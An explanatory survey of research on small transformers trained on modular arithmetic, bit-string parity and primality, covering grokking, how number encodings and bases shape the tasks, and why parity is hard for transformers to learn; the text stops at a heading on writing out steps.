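# Why modular arithmetic and primality tasks serve as probes of reasoning in small transformer models

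## What are these tasks, and why use them to study reasoning?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts what should follow. Very large ones run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers also build very small ones, with one to about six layers, and train each from scratch on a single mathematical task, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, deciding whether a string of bits holds an even or an odd number of ones, or deciding whether a number is prime. The aim is to learn how the network gets its answers. This is much easier than it is for a model trained on a large part of the internet, because the right answer is always available, mathematicians already know several ways to reach it, and the network is small enough to examine in detail.

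### How a small transformer produces an answer

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained and analyzed a single-layer network. Models take in their input as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. This network's input has three tokens: a number *a*, a number *b* and an equals sign, with both numbers between 0 and 112. The correct output is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113.

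This network first converts each token into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that training adjusts. It then adds a second list to the embedding to mark the token's position in the sequence. The embeddings start out random, so they don't initially encode that 5 and 6 are consecutive.

An attention layer then moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each pair of positions and gives every position a weighted mixture of information from the others. Four attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The equals sign starts with the same representation for every sum, and its position gets information about *a* and *b* through attention.

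The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), comes next. It works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a table of weights to get 512 new values, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by a second table to get back to 128 values. Attention and the feed-forward layer both add their results to the running list instead of replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total, the residual stream, as central to analyzing transformers, because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate components. Finally, another table of weights turns the list at the equals sign into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the model picks the answer with the highest score.

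A single pass is one run through the network. The number of layers fixes how much computation a pass contains, however hard the question is. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. The one-layer network above can't do this, so it must answer in a single pass.

Training begins from random weights. At each step, an optimiser compares the scores with the correct answers and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Experimenters keep some inputs out of training and test the network on them, because a network can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on a range of operations, including finding the remainder when *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* is divided by 97. On that operation,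 the networks memorised the training examples but never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of all possible equations. On several others, the networks did learn to answer held-out inputs correctly, sometimes long after memorising the training examples. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

### The tasks

Modular arithmetic works with the remainder left after dividing by a fixed number. The fixed number is called the modulus and the remainder is called the residue, so 9 has residue 2 for modulus 7. In modular addition, the network receives two numbers and must give the residue of their sum. With modulus 12, this works like adding hours on a clock face, and 5 + 7 gives 0. With modulus 113, 100 + 50 = 150, which gives 37. Modular multiplication uses the product instead of the sum, so with modulus 113, 10 × 12 = 120, which gives 7.

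Power and colleagues treat such a task as a table with a row for every *a*, a column for every *b* and the answer in each cell. The network learns from some of the cells and has to fill in the rest, which they compare to solving a Sudoku puzzle. They also point out that multiplying nonzero residues modulo a prime *p* is the same as addition modulo *p* − 1 with the symbols renamed. This is because every nonzero residue is a power of a single number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. For modulus 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, starting from 2⁰. To multiply 4 by 3, add their exponents to get 2 + 3 = 5. The cycle has length four, so an exponent of 5 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 2¹ = 2, the residue of 12. A network that receives every number as an unrelated symbol therefore cannot distinguish this multiplication from addition modulo *p* − 1.

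That equivalence fails when the modulus is composite. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies the full multiplication table modulo 165, where 3 × 55 leaves a remainder of 0 although neither number is 0. Products like this lose information, because the answer and one factor don't determine the other factor.

In the parity task, the answer is "odd" if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and "even" otherwise, so 1101, with three ones, has odd parity. Sparse parity applies the same rule to a few fixed positions and ignores the others, and the network isn't told which positions count. If positions 1, 4 and 6 count, the relevant bits of 10110010 are 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is "even". Most of the difficulty is in finding the positions. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) uses 3 positions out of 20, which allows 1,140 different choices. Some papers, such as *Tuning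 the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), write the bits as +1 and −1, which makes the parity the product of the bits that count.

Primality classification means labelling a whole number as prime or composite. For example, 97 is prime, while 91 looks prime to many people but equals 7 × 13. Near a million, only about one number in fourteen is prime, so a network that always answered "composite" would be right about 93% of the time. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, therefore draw equal numbers of primes and composites. They also use only numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, because any multi-digit number with a different ending is divisible by 2 or 5, and the network could identify it as composite from the last digit alone.

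### Two meanings of "parity"

The parity of an integer means whether it is even or odd, which is different from whether its binary form has an even or odd number of ones. The number 3 is odd, for example, but its binary form, 11, has two ones and therefore even parity. These are very different problems for a network, because the last binary digit alone determines whether an integer is even, while the parity of a string depends on every digit.

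Papers use "parity" for both the bit-string property and the evenness of an integer. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) uses the string version, asking whether the letter *b* occurs an even or odd number of times. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) uses it for evenness, where the answer is a bit already present in the input. Singhal and colleagues use both senses in one paper. Several of their tasks are parities of bit strings, but "parity" is also among the simple digit rules that a language model tried while looking for a primality test. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses a third sense, whether a reordering of objects takes an even or odd number of swaps. A reader who sees that a network "learned parity" should check which sense is meant. Using "evenness" for integers avoids most of the confusion.

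### What makes the tasks controlled

According to *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), the main attraction of these tasks is that researchers can compare a model's success with the computation it has learned. This comparison requires a task that the experimenter controls in every detail.

The labels are computed, so they are unambiguous and don't depend on annotators' judgment. For small moduli, it is also possible to list every question. Modulus 113 gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested on all of the remaining 8,940 or so. Together the two sets cover the whole task, so accuracy on the held-out pairs has no sampling error. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) still uses 30% of the pairs for training, with moduli 59, 97 and 113.

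However, testing every input soon becomes impossible as the numbers grow. There are just over a million 20-bit strings, which is manageable, but around 10⁹⁷ primes with 100 digits. Singhal and colleagues test on 10,000 examples, which is enough to measure accuracy but would not expose a rule that fails on one number in a million. The claim that a network solved the task can therefore be stronger for modular addition than for primality.

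Experimenters can also set the difficulty. In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026), the network must find between one and six marked values in a sequence of 32 tokens, ignore the rest, and give the sum of the marked values modulo 8 or 16. Adding a marked value makes the problem longer but keeps it the same kind of problem. This control is useful because, as *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) explains, an experimenter who holds the model, the training procedure and the task fixed can trace a change in the learning curve to the one thing that varied.

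Difficulty is harder to compare between tasks. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained networks on eight tasks at three difficulty levels each. At the middle level, the smallest network reached Billa's threshold of 50% accuracy on parity after 900 training steps and on modular arithmetic after 6,500. This is weak evidence that parity is easier, because parity has only two possible answers and guessing already scores about 50%. The strings at that level also had only six bits, which makes the task very different from parity on longer strings. There are just 64 six-bit strings, and the network had been trained on each one dozens of times by step 900.

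These tasks have known algorithms that researchers can look for inside the network. Modular addition can be done by adding the numbers and subtracting the modulus if the total reaches it. Parity can be computed by reading along the string and flipping a stored bit at each 1. For primality, the simplest method is trial division, which tries each possible divisor up to the number's square root. A network may learn a different method. Nanda and colleagues found that theirs added by rotating around a circle, which they could recognise and confirm because the mathematics was already familiar.

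Finally, a small transformer trained only on numbered symbols has no outside knowledge to draw on. A large language model that correctly calls 91 composite may have seen that fact in its training text. The small transformer has seen only its training examples, and in the setup of Power and colleagues it doesn't receive the numbers' digits. This rules out recall of outside facts, but it doesn't rule out all shortcuts. If the set of numbers is poorly chosen, for example, a model can score well on primality by using only the last digit.

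### What "reasoning" means here

In this line of work, reasoning means applying a general rule to unseen inputs by computing, inside the network, intermediate quantities that the rule uses, such as a running count of ones or an angle that represents a sum. Held-out inputs test whether the network has a general rule, because a lookup table fails on them. A network that calls a number prime because of its last digit does apply a rule to new inputs, but the rule is wrong.

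Reasoning in this sense is much narrower than in everyday use. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of work on large language models, includes commonsense, visual, temporal and social reasoning alongside mathematics. Some evidence also suggests that skill at formal problems does not automatically carry over to other kinds of reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that models trained to reason did almost perfectly where everyday inference agrees with textbook logic. They matched everyday inference much less well where the two differ, and tasks about remainders include no cases of that kind.

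Some researchers would drop the word "reasoning" altogether when describing language models. Højer (2025), for example, prefers "inference". *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* surveys definitions of reasoning and finds that most define it as thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer argues that language models do not fit this description, because training rewards the likely next token and does not enforce logical consistency. On this view, any logic in the output reflects regularities in the data and may break down without warning.

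The point about guarantees seems right, and the networks that memorised Power and colleagues' cubic formula illustrate it. But researchers can find out whether a particular trained network follows a rule consistently by checking all 12,769 possible inputs, and then look at the weights to see why. Those results are useful even to someone who fully accepts the objection to the word "reasoning". Højer proposes a similar research programme, training toy transformers on synthetic data with a known logical structure.

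### Why these three tasks belong together

All three tasks concern remainders. Parity is the sum of the bits modulo 2, and a number is composite exactly when dividing it by some smaller number above 1 leaves remainder 0. The tasks differ in how much their structure helps a learner.

In modular addition, raising *a* by one always moves the answer one step around the circle of remainders, whatever *b* is, and a compact algebraic solution exploits this regularity. Parity has an equally short rule, but flipping any one bit reverses the answer, so a network that correctly handles 99 bits out of 100 can still only guess on random strings.

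Primality has exact formulas, but no known simple one. For example, a number *n* greater than 1 is prime precisely when *n* divides (*n* − 1)! + 1, so 7 passes because 720 + 1 = 7 × 103. Evaluating this takes about *n* multiplications, which is impractical for a number with 100 digits. Fast methods are procedures with many steps. According to Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena's *Primes is in P*, Gary Miller found one in 1975 that was certain to be both fast and correct only if the extended Riemann hypothesis held. Their paper gives a different method that doesn't need this condition, and the proof of the generalised hypothesis discussed in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) has since removed it for Miller's method too. Computers can therefore decide primality quickly and without error, but the known methods look nothing like a short calculation that a few layers could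 perform in a single pass.

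## How does the way a number is written change what the task tests?

A network can receive the number 2026 as a single symbol, as the digits 2, 0, 2 and 6, or as a list of remainders. The choice changes how much computation the network must do. For example, the last digit is enough to tell whether 2026 is even in base 10, but in base 3, where the number is written 2210001, the answer depends on all seven digits. A network's score on evenness or primality is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the encoding.

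### One token per number

Power and colleagues encoded every number as an unrelated symbol, so swapping the symbols for 5 and 80 throughout the data would leave the network with the same problem. The network has to infer any order or pattern among the numbers from the answers.

In one of Power and colleagues' operations, with modulus 97, the answer is *x*/*y* when *y* is odd and *x* − *y* when *y* is even. (Here *x*/*y* means the residue that gives *x* when multiplied by *y*.) The symbols don't show whether a number is odd or even, so the network can only separate the two groups by the pattern of answers. The networks still generalised to held-out pairs.

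Giving each number its own symbol works for modular addition because every number appears in many equations. In Nanda and colleagues' training set, each number appeared about 34 times in first position and 34 times in second. But if the task is to classify a single number as prime or composite, a held-out number is a symbol that never occurred in training, so the network can only guess. Primality experiments therefore need an encoding whose parts recur across numbers.

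Writing each number as one token can also remove the modular structure from a task. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters, far larger than the transformers discussed so far, on ordinary addition. When every number was one token and no sum exceeded 999, the total never wrapped around, so the same equations were correct modulo 1000, modulo 1111 or with no modulus. The embeddings varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and a simple classifier could not read residues from them.

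The result was different when numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens. Each output token is then a sum modulo 1000, including any carry, and the classifier recovered residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When Fu and colleagues changed the base, the classifier recovered residues modulo 3, 5 and 15 for addition in base 15, but did no better than chance in base 16. Residues found inside a network may therefore be there because of the notation.

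### Digits in a base

Suppose a number *n* has digits *d*₀, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on in base *b*, counted from the right. Then *n* = *d*₀ + *d*₁*b* + *d*₂*b*² + …. Replacing each power of *b* by its remainder modulo *m* doesn't change the remainder of the total, so

*n* mod *m* = (*d*₀*w*₀ + *d*₁*w*₁ + *d*₂*w*₂ + …) mod *m*, where *wᵢ* = *bⁱ* mod *m*.

The weights *wᵢ* determine how much of the number a network has to use.

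If *m* divides some power *bᵏ*, the weights are zero from position *k* onwards, so the last *k* digits determine the remainder modulo *m*. In base 10, the last digit gives the remainder modulo 2 or 5, and the last two digits give it modulo 4. A prime classifier given numbers in base 150 can reject multiples of 2, 3 and 5 from the last digit alone, because 2, 3 and 5 all divide 150.

If *m* divides *b* − 1, every power of *b* leaves remainder 1 when divided by *m*, so a number has the same remainder as its digit sum. In base 10, this gives the school rule for divisibility by 3 and 9. For example, 3 divides 123 because it divides the digit sum, 6.

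For any other *m*, every digit affects the remainder and the weights are not all the same. Modulo 7 in base 10, the weights from right to left are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then they repeat. For 2026 the sum is 6×1 + 2×3 + 0×2 + 2×6 = 24, which leaves remainder 3. The order of the digits matters. The number 2062 has the same digits as 2026, and therefore the same remainder modulo 3, but it leaves remainder 4 modulo 7.

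In base 2 or base 10, you can tell whether a number is even from its last digit. In base 3 you need to check whether the sum of its digits is even, because 2 = 3 − 1. For example, 13 is 111 in base 3, and its digit sum is 3, which is odd. A digit 2 doesn't change whether the sum is even, so it is enough to count the 1s. Testing evenness in base 3 is therefore the parity task from the previous section, with 0 and 2 both treated as the zero bit.

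### Remainders modulo 2 and 3 in practice

In *Classification of integers based on residue classes via modern deep learning algorithms*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested how much such differences affect learning. They drew integers below 2³² and trained several kinds of network to give the remainder modulo 2 or 3. The table gives the accuracy of a small feed-forward network with layers of 64 and 32 neurons.

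| Input | Modulo 2 | Modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The number as a single quantity | 50.1% | 33.4% |
| Binary digits | 100% | 39.6% |
| Base-3 digits | 53.7% | 100% |
| Decimal digits | 86.4% | 34.3% |
| Decimal digits and their sum | not tested | 33.5% |
| Decimal digits and their sum modulo 3 | not tested | 100% |

Writing a number in binary makes it trivial to tell whether it is even, since the last digit gives the answer, but barely helps with finding its remainder modulo 3. Writing it in base 3 does the reverse. In either base, guessing scores 50% modulo 2 and 33.3% modulo 3.

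The 86.4% accuracy for evenness from decimal digits is surprisingly low, since the last digit alone determines whether a number is even. The network probably struggled because it received each digit as a quantity, so it had to learn a function whose output alternates as the digit goes from 0 to 9. BERT, a pretrained transformer that gives every token its own embedding, scored 100% on the same digits.

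Given only a number's digits, BERT predicted the remainder modulo 3 no better than chance (33.6%), but it scored 100% when it also received the digit sum. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining and its embeddings. The embeddings alone may explain it, because there are fewer than a hundred possible sums and BERT only had to learn which remainder goes with each. The feed-forward network, which received the sum as another numeric input, stayed at chance.

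They also tried linear regression on sine and cosine waves, and 150 examples were enough for perfect scores modulo 3 and modulo 7. For modulus 3, the fitted formula is approximately

*n* mod 3 = 1 − cos(2π*n*/3) − 0.577 sin(2π*n*/3),

which gives 0, 1 and 2 for *n* = 0, 1 and 2 and then repeats. This is less impressive than it looks. A wave with period 3 has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder, so the answer is already in the input.

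Wu and colleagues conclude that no feasible increase in model size or training data can make up for badly chosen features. That conclusion seems too strong given their evidence, which comes mostly from small networks and short training runs. Much longer training on a harder task gives a more mixed result.

### The Collatz experiments

The Collatz rule halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into (3*n* + 1)/2. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained transformers on what they call a long Collatz step. The step starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. The sequence from 7 is 7, 11, 17, 26, 13, so the correct output is 13.

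Charton and Narayanan trained a separate transformer for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples with odd numbers up to 10¹². Each transformer had four layers to process the input and one to write the output.

Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. It was at least 81% in every even base. Accuracy was below 72% in 23 of the 28 odd bases, and the highest among them was about 89%, in base 33.

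The binary form of the number explains most of this. For example, 7 is 111 in binary, and the three 1s at its end mean the odd rule applies three times. The last few binary digits also determine the number of halvings. In base 16 or 32, each digit is a group of bits, and in base 24 the last digit gives the remainder modulo 8. But in an odd base, any remainder modulo a power of 2 depends on every digit.

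The odd-base models still learned some of these remainders. The base-11 model was almost always right on inputs with remainder 1, 9 or 11 modulo 16 and almost always wrong on the others. Those are three of the eight odd remainders, which accounts for its 37% accuracy. Models in all bases learned the same classes of input in the same order, but some learned many more classes than others. So with enough training, a model can extract at least a few remainders from an unhelpful notation, contrary to what Wu and colleagues' results suggest.

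It is unclear how the odd-base models do this. Converting the input to binary first would be the obvious method, but Charton and Narayanan trained separate models on base conversion alone, and nearly all failed. Only eight reached 98% accuracy, all on easy pairs such as base 4 to base 8 or base 12 to base 24.

The base in which the answer is written also matters. The correct answer is always odd, and the base-24 and base-32 models never produced an even one, because in those bases the last digit shows whether a number is odd or even. A quarter of the base-27 model's answers were even, although its training data contained no even answers.

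Charton and Narayanan then asked models to predict only how many times the odd rule and the halving rule each apply, which removes all the arithmetic. Models in bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 scored 100%. Models in odd bases answered "one and one" every time and scored 25%, even though models in many of the same bases had scored 55% to 71% on the full step. Charton and Narayanan suspect that training got stuck because this constant answer is often at least half right.

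*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that no base is inherently easy. The task is a single step, from *n* to *n*/2 if *n* is even and to 3*n* + 1 if it is odd. The paper measures how many training integers a transformer needs to reach 90% accuracy on held-out ones.

The prediction, made before training, was that models would need less data in bases divisible by 3 because of how carries work in 3*n* + 1. In base 6, a digit 2 becomes 6, 7 or 8 depending on the carry it receives, and it passes on a carry of 1 in every case. In base 8, the same digit passes on 0 if the result is 6 or 7 and 1 if the result is 8. An incoming carry can therefore affect several digits in base 8, but only one in base 6 or any other base divisible by 3.

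Base 6 needed about 400 integers, base 8 about 6,200 and base 2 about 7,300. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez replaced 3*n* + 1 with 5*n* + 1, the bases divisible by 5 became the easy ones, and bases 6 and 12 became as hard as 8 and 16. Each base had only two runs, but the runs agreed closely and the gaps between the easy and hard bases were large.

With enough data, models reached full accuracy on this task in every base, so the notation changed only how much data they needed. The bases also rank differently here than on the long step, where base 8 did slightly better than base 6. The base similarly affects which common divisors a transformer learns to recognise.

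Notation can also mislead researchers who look inside the network. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a simple classifier could read *n* mod 8 from a base-8 model about as easily before training as after. That remainder is the last input digit, so finding it inside a trained model is not evidence that the model learned to compute it.

### Lists of residues

In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) replaced each number's digits with a list of its remainders modulo the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. The number 25 becomes 1 modulo 2, 1 modulo 3, 0 modulo 5 and so on, up to 25 modulo 541. By the Chinese remainder theorem, every number in the experiments has a unique list. Addition and multiplication work on each remainder separately, and one of these primes divides the number if and only if the remainder for that prime is 0.

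For primality, this encoding can leave the network very little to compute. The next prime after 541 is 547, so every composite number below 547² = 299,209 is divisible by a prime no larger than 541 and has a 0 in its list of remainders. A number between 542 and that limit is prime exactly when its list contains no 0. A perfect score in that range would show only that the network had learned to look for a zero.

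Other properties that are easy to read from a number's digits, such as its size, are hard to read from the list of remainders. Lowry-Duda trained four-layer transformers to tell whether a number up to 10¹³ was in the lower half of the range, and the models did no better than chance. They also did badly at finding *n* mod 4, although *n* mod 2 was in the list, and they could not find *n* mod 3 when its entry was missing. Bae and Lee (2026), in *Numbers Already Carry Their Own Embeddings*, preserve information about size by giving the network the number's value alongside its digits in several prime bases.

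*Prime Fourier Embeddings* (Hwang, Bae and Lee, 2026) turns the remainders into angles. For each prime *p*, the number *a* becomes a point on a circle at angle 2π*a*/*p*, and the network receives the cosine and sine of that angle. Numbers with the same remainder modulo *p* share a point, and adding *b* rotates the point by 2π*b*/*p*. The encoding does the same for the powers *p*² to *p*⁶. It covers the primes from 3 to 59 and leaves out 2 because sin(π*a*) is zero for every whole number *a*.

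Hwang and colleagues trained a small feed-forward classifier, not a transformer, to compute (*a* + *b*) mod *p*. They set all the encoding's values for one prime, which they call its row, to zero and measured how much accuracy fell without retraining the classifier. When the encoding included ten or more primes, zeroing the row for the modulus lowered accuracy by 82 to 92 percentage points, while zeroing another prime's row lowered it by 3 to 9 points on average.

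Results for composite moduli matched what the Chinese remainder theorem predicts. For example, the sum 13 + 15 leaves remainder 1 modulo 3 and remainder 0 modulo 7, and together these determine its remainder modulo 21, which is 7. The classifier relied on the rows for the prime factors of the modulus, and removing the other rows had no detectable effect in 77% of the configurations.

As a control, Hwang and colleagues shuffled the same cosines and sines so that the rows no longer matched the primes. Removing the row assigned to the modulus then lowered performance by 10 to 55 points, and removing other rows lowered it by 14 to 46. They take this as evidence that the clean separation comes from the structure of the encoding and would not appear in every network that can add modulo *p*. That is probably right, but the control is weaker than it sounds because the shuffle seems to scatter each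 prime's values across many rows before training begins, so removing almost any row would lower performance somewhat. All the runs also used a single random seed.

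## Why is parity hard for a transformer, and why does writing out the steps help?

The simplest way to find the parity of a string is to read along it and flip a stored bit at each 1. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which handles all positions at once, so it can't do this for long strings in a single pass and needs a method with only a few steps.

A transformer could fail at parity because no setting of its weights computes it, or because training doesn't find a setting that does. Theorists began with the first possibility, but the second matters more.

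### What a transformer can express

Researchers often compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. AC0 and TC0 are classes of functions that circuits can compute when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. AC0 circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and each AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. TC0 circuits can also use threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are 1.

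Parity is in TC0 because threshold gates can check whether a string has at least a given number of ones. The string 1011 has at least three ones but not at least four, so it has exactly three, which is odd. A circuit can make this check for every odd number up to the string's length at the same time.

Merrick Furst and colleagues proved in 1984 that parity is outside AC0. A single 0 input makes an AND gate output 0, and a single 1 input makes an OR gate output 1. So by fixing some of the input bits, you can simplify a shallow circuit until its output depends on only a few of the bits that are still free, whereas parity depends on all of them.

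*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) adapted this strategy to transformers with hard attention, where each head reads only the highest-scoring position. For any such transformer, one can fix 1% of the bits in a long string so that the output depends on at most *c* of the others, where *c* doesn't grow with the string's length. Flipping an unfixed bit that the output doesn't depend on still changes the parity, so the transformer must get one of the two strings wrong.

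Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted mixture of all positions and can therefore count. Hahn proved a weaker result for these, that changing one symbol moves the output by an amount proportional to at most 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the string. As strings get longer, the outputs for odd and even strings therefore move closer together, and the probability of the right answer approaches one half. But a network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 every time still has perfect accuracy.

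Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that does just this. Let *k* be the number of ones and *n* the length, including a start symbol at position 0. In the first layer, a head that weights all positions equally computes the average, *k*/*n*. Each position *i* also carries the value *i*/*n*, so the feed-forward layer can compute

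[max(0, *k* − *i* − 1) − 2 max(0, *k* − *i*) + max(0, *k* − *i* + 1)] / *n*,

which equals 1/*n* at position *k* and 0 everywhere else. The second layer then finds out whether the marked position is odd or even. One of its heads gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions, and the difference between them is positive exactly when *k* is odd.

For even *n*, the final score is ±2 tanh(*c*)/*n*², where *c* sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, the network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5000004. It was still right on every string that Chiang and Cholak tested, at lengths up to 1,000.

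Layer normalisation, a standard component, can fix the low confidence. It divides a list of values by their standard deviation to give them a fixed spread, so a tiny score can come out at full size. Confidence then stays the same at every string length, but only if nothing is added to the variance before dividing. In practice, implementations add a small constant, so confidence still falls towards chance on long strings.

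This construction also needs the input length *n* in advance, because the encoding of position *i* includes *i*/*n*. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer construction that doesn't need the length or layer normalisation. So transformers with soft attention can express parity without unrealistic assumptions.

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their own construction and the same position values, but none of them learned parity, and many other settings failed too. To see why, they took their constructed solution and varied only the weight that computes *k*/*n*. The loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) swung rapidly up and down. In a string with 500 ones, raising that weight by 0.2% makes the network count 501 and give the opposite answer. An optimiser that started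 slightly away from the right value would have no slope to follow towards it.

### No partial credit

Training relies on partly correct solutions scoring better than wrong ones. For example, the majority function outputs 1 when more than half the bits are ones. On random three-bit strings, a network that copies the first bit is right 75% of the time, so learning to use just one bit reduces the error.

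On uniformly random strings, parity gives no such reward. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity is the product of the bits, and any function *g* that does not depend on all of them has exactly zero correlation with it. To see why, we can pair up the strings that differ only in one bit that *g* does not depend on. *g* has the same value on both strings in a pair, but the parity has opposite signs, so the two products of *g* and parity cancel.

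The same reasoning shows that the parities of two different subsets of bits are uncorrelated. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) apply this to *k*-parity, the general form of sparse parity, in which *k* of the *d* bits are relevant. If 32 of 64 bits are relevant, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. Kim and Suzuki use an earlier theorem to bound how much the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, depends on which subset is correct. Its variance across subsets is at most *F*²/*N*, where *F* limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights and *N* is the number of subsets. When *N* is this large, the gradient is almost the same for every subset, and a tiny amount of noise hides the difference.

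Each example is an equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can solve the system with about as many examples as there are bits. The examples therefore contain enough information, and the difficulty comes from averaging them into one gradient. The theorem is also a worst-case result, because it covers noise chosen by an adversary.

When parity is taken over all the bits, there is no subset to search for. Transformers still have trouble with long strings, so there must be another obstacle.

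### Sensitivity and sharp solutions

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why parity is hard in terms of average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output, averaged over all strings of length *n*.

| Function | General rule | 3 bits | 101 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | grows like √*n* | 1.5 | about 8 |
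| Parity | *n* | 3 | 101 |

Majority scores low because flipping one bit can change it only when the ones and zeros are almost balanced. Parity has the highest possible score because every flip changes it.

Average sensitivity also shows how many layers parity needs. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows roughly like √*n* at most. In a single layer, each attention head's output at the last position is a ratio of two sums with one term per bit. Whether the network answers 1 then depends on a fixed set of polynomial inequalities in the bits, and a known theorem limits how sensitive such conditions can be. Two layers are therefore the minimum, assuming that a single network must handle all lengths. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that one layer is enough if the feed-forward layer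 can grow with the string, because that layer can store the right answer for every possible count of 1s.

Hahn and Rofin's main theorem is about how fragile a solution is once a network has it. They add a random change of size *ρ* to the weights and measure the average squared change in the output over all strings of length *n*. This is the solution's sharpness, *S*(*ρ*, *n*). For a network that answers +1 or −1, they prove that

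lim (*ρ* → 0) lim inf (*n* → ∞) *S*(*ρ*, *n*) ≥ lim inf (*n* → ∞) (average sensitivity / *n*) − *δ*,

where *δ* is negligible if the network is wide compared with its depth.

The theorem lets the strings grow first, while the change to the weights stays fixed, so any change, however small, does substantial damage on long enough strings. For parity the right-hand side is close to 1, which is the squared change if every answer moved from +1 or −1 to 0. For majority and the first bit the ratio tends to 0, so the theorem doesn't require their solutions to be sharp.

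The proof relies on the fact that attention averages. In a string of a thousand bits, flipping one bit changes a uniform average by about a thousandth, and the network must amplify this difference enough to reverse the answer. Large weights can do some of this, and so can layer normalisation, which amplifies most when the values it receives are nearly equal, because it then divides by a very small number. Hahn and Rofin show that for parity, the weights or this amplification must grow with the length of the string. But a random change to the weights spreads out the nearly equal values, which reduces the amplification and makes the network much less sensitive to its input. The weight settings that solve parity are therefore isolated, and nearby settings compute a different function.

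The experiments fit this account. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness rose sharply just as the loss dropped to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that failed to learn the function, so these results describe only the solutions that networks found, not how often they found one.

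A separate experiment used random functions of ten bits. Transformers were trained on the outputs for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings and then predicted the rest. The functions they learned were less sensitive than the true ones, and networks fitted to the learned functions had flatter solutions than networks fitted to the true ones. This bias toward low sensitivity works against parity most of all, because parity is as sensitive as a function can be.

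The theorem concerns very long strings, covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, and describes the loss surface but not the path training takes across it. It therefore doesn't strictly prove that training fails. Still, it explains more than the earlier 1/*n* bound, which suggested that even returning the first bit of a string would be hard to learn, although transformers learn that function well.

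### Why sparse parity is easier

If the parity depends on only *k* bits, the average sensitivity is *k*, however long the string is. For 3 relevant bits out of 1,000, the ratio in the theorem is 0.003. The network can concentrate its attention on those three positions, so each bit makes up about a third of the mixture and needs no extreme amplification. A solution can therefore still work after small changes to its weights.

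The transformer still has to find the right positions, which gets harder as *k* grows. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) trained transformers on such tasks for 10,000 steps. Networks that reused a fixed set of 8,000 examples reliably learned parities of 16 bits, while networks that always received fresh examples failed beyond 10 bits. More varied data slowed learning even without the limit on steps, although fresh examples contain more information. Kim and Suzuki's argument about gradients may explain why. The parities of different subsets are no longer exactly uncorrelated on a small fixed set, so one guess is that the optimiser can follow chance patterns in it.

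### Writing out the steps

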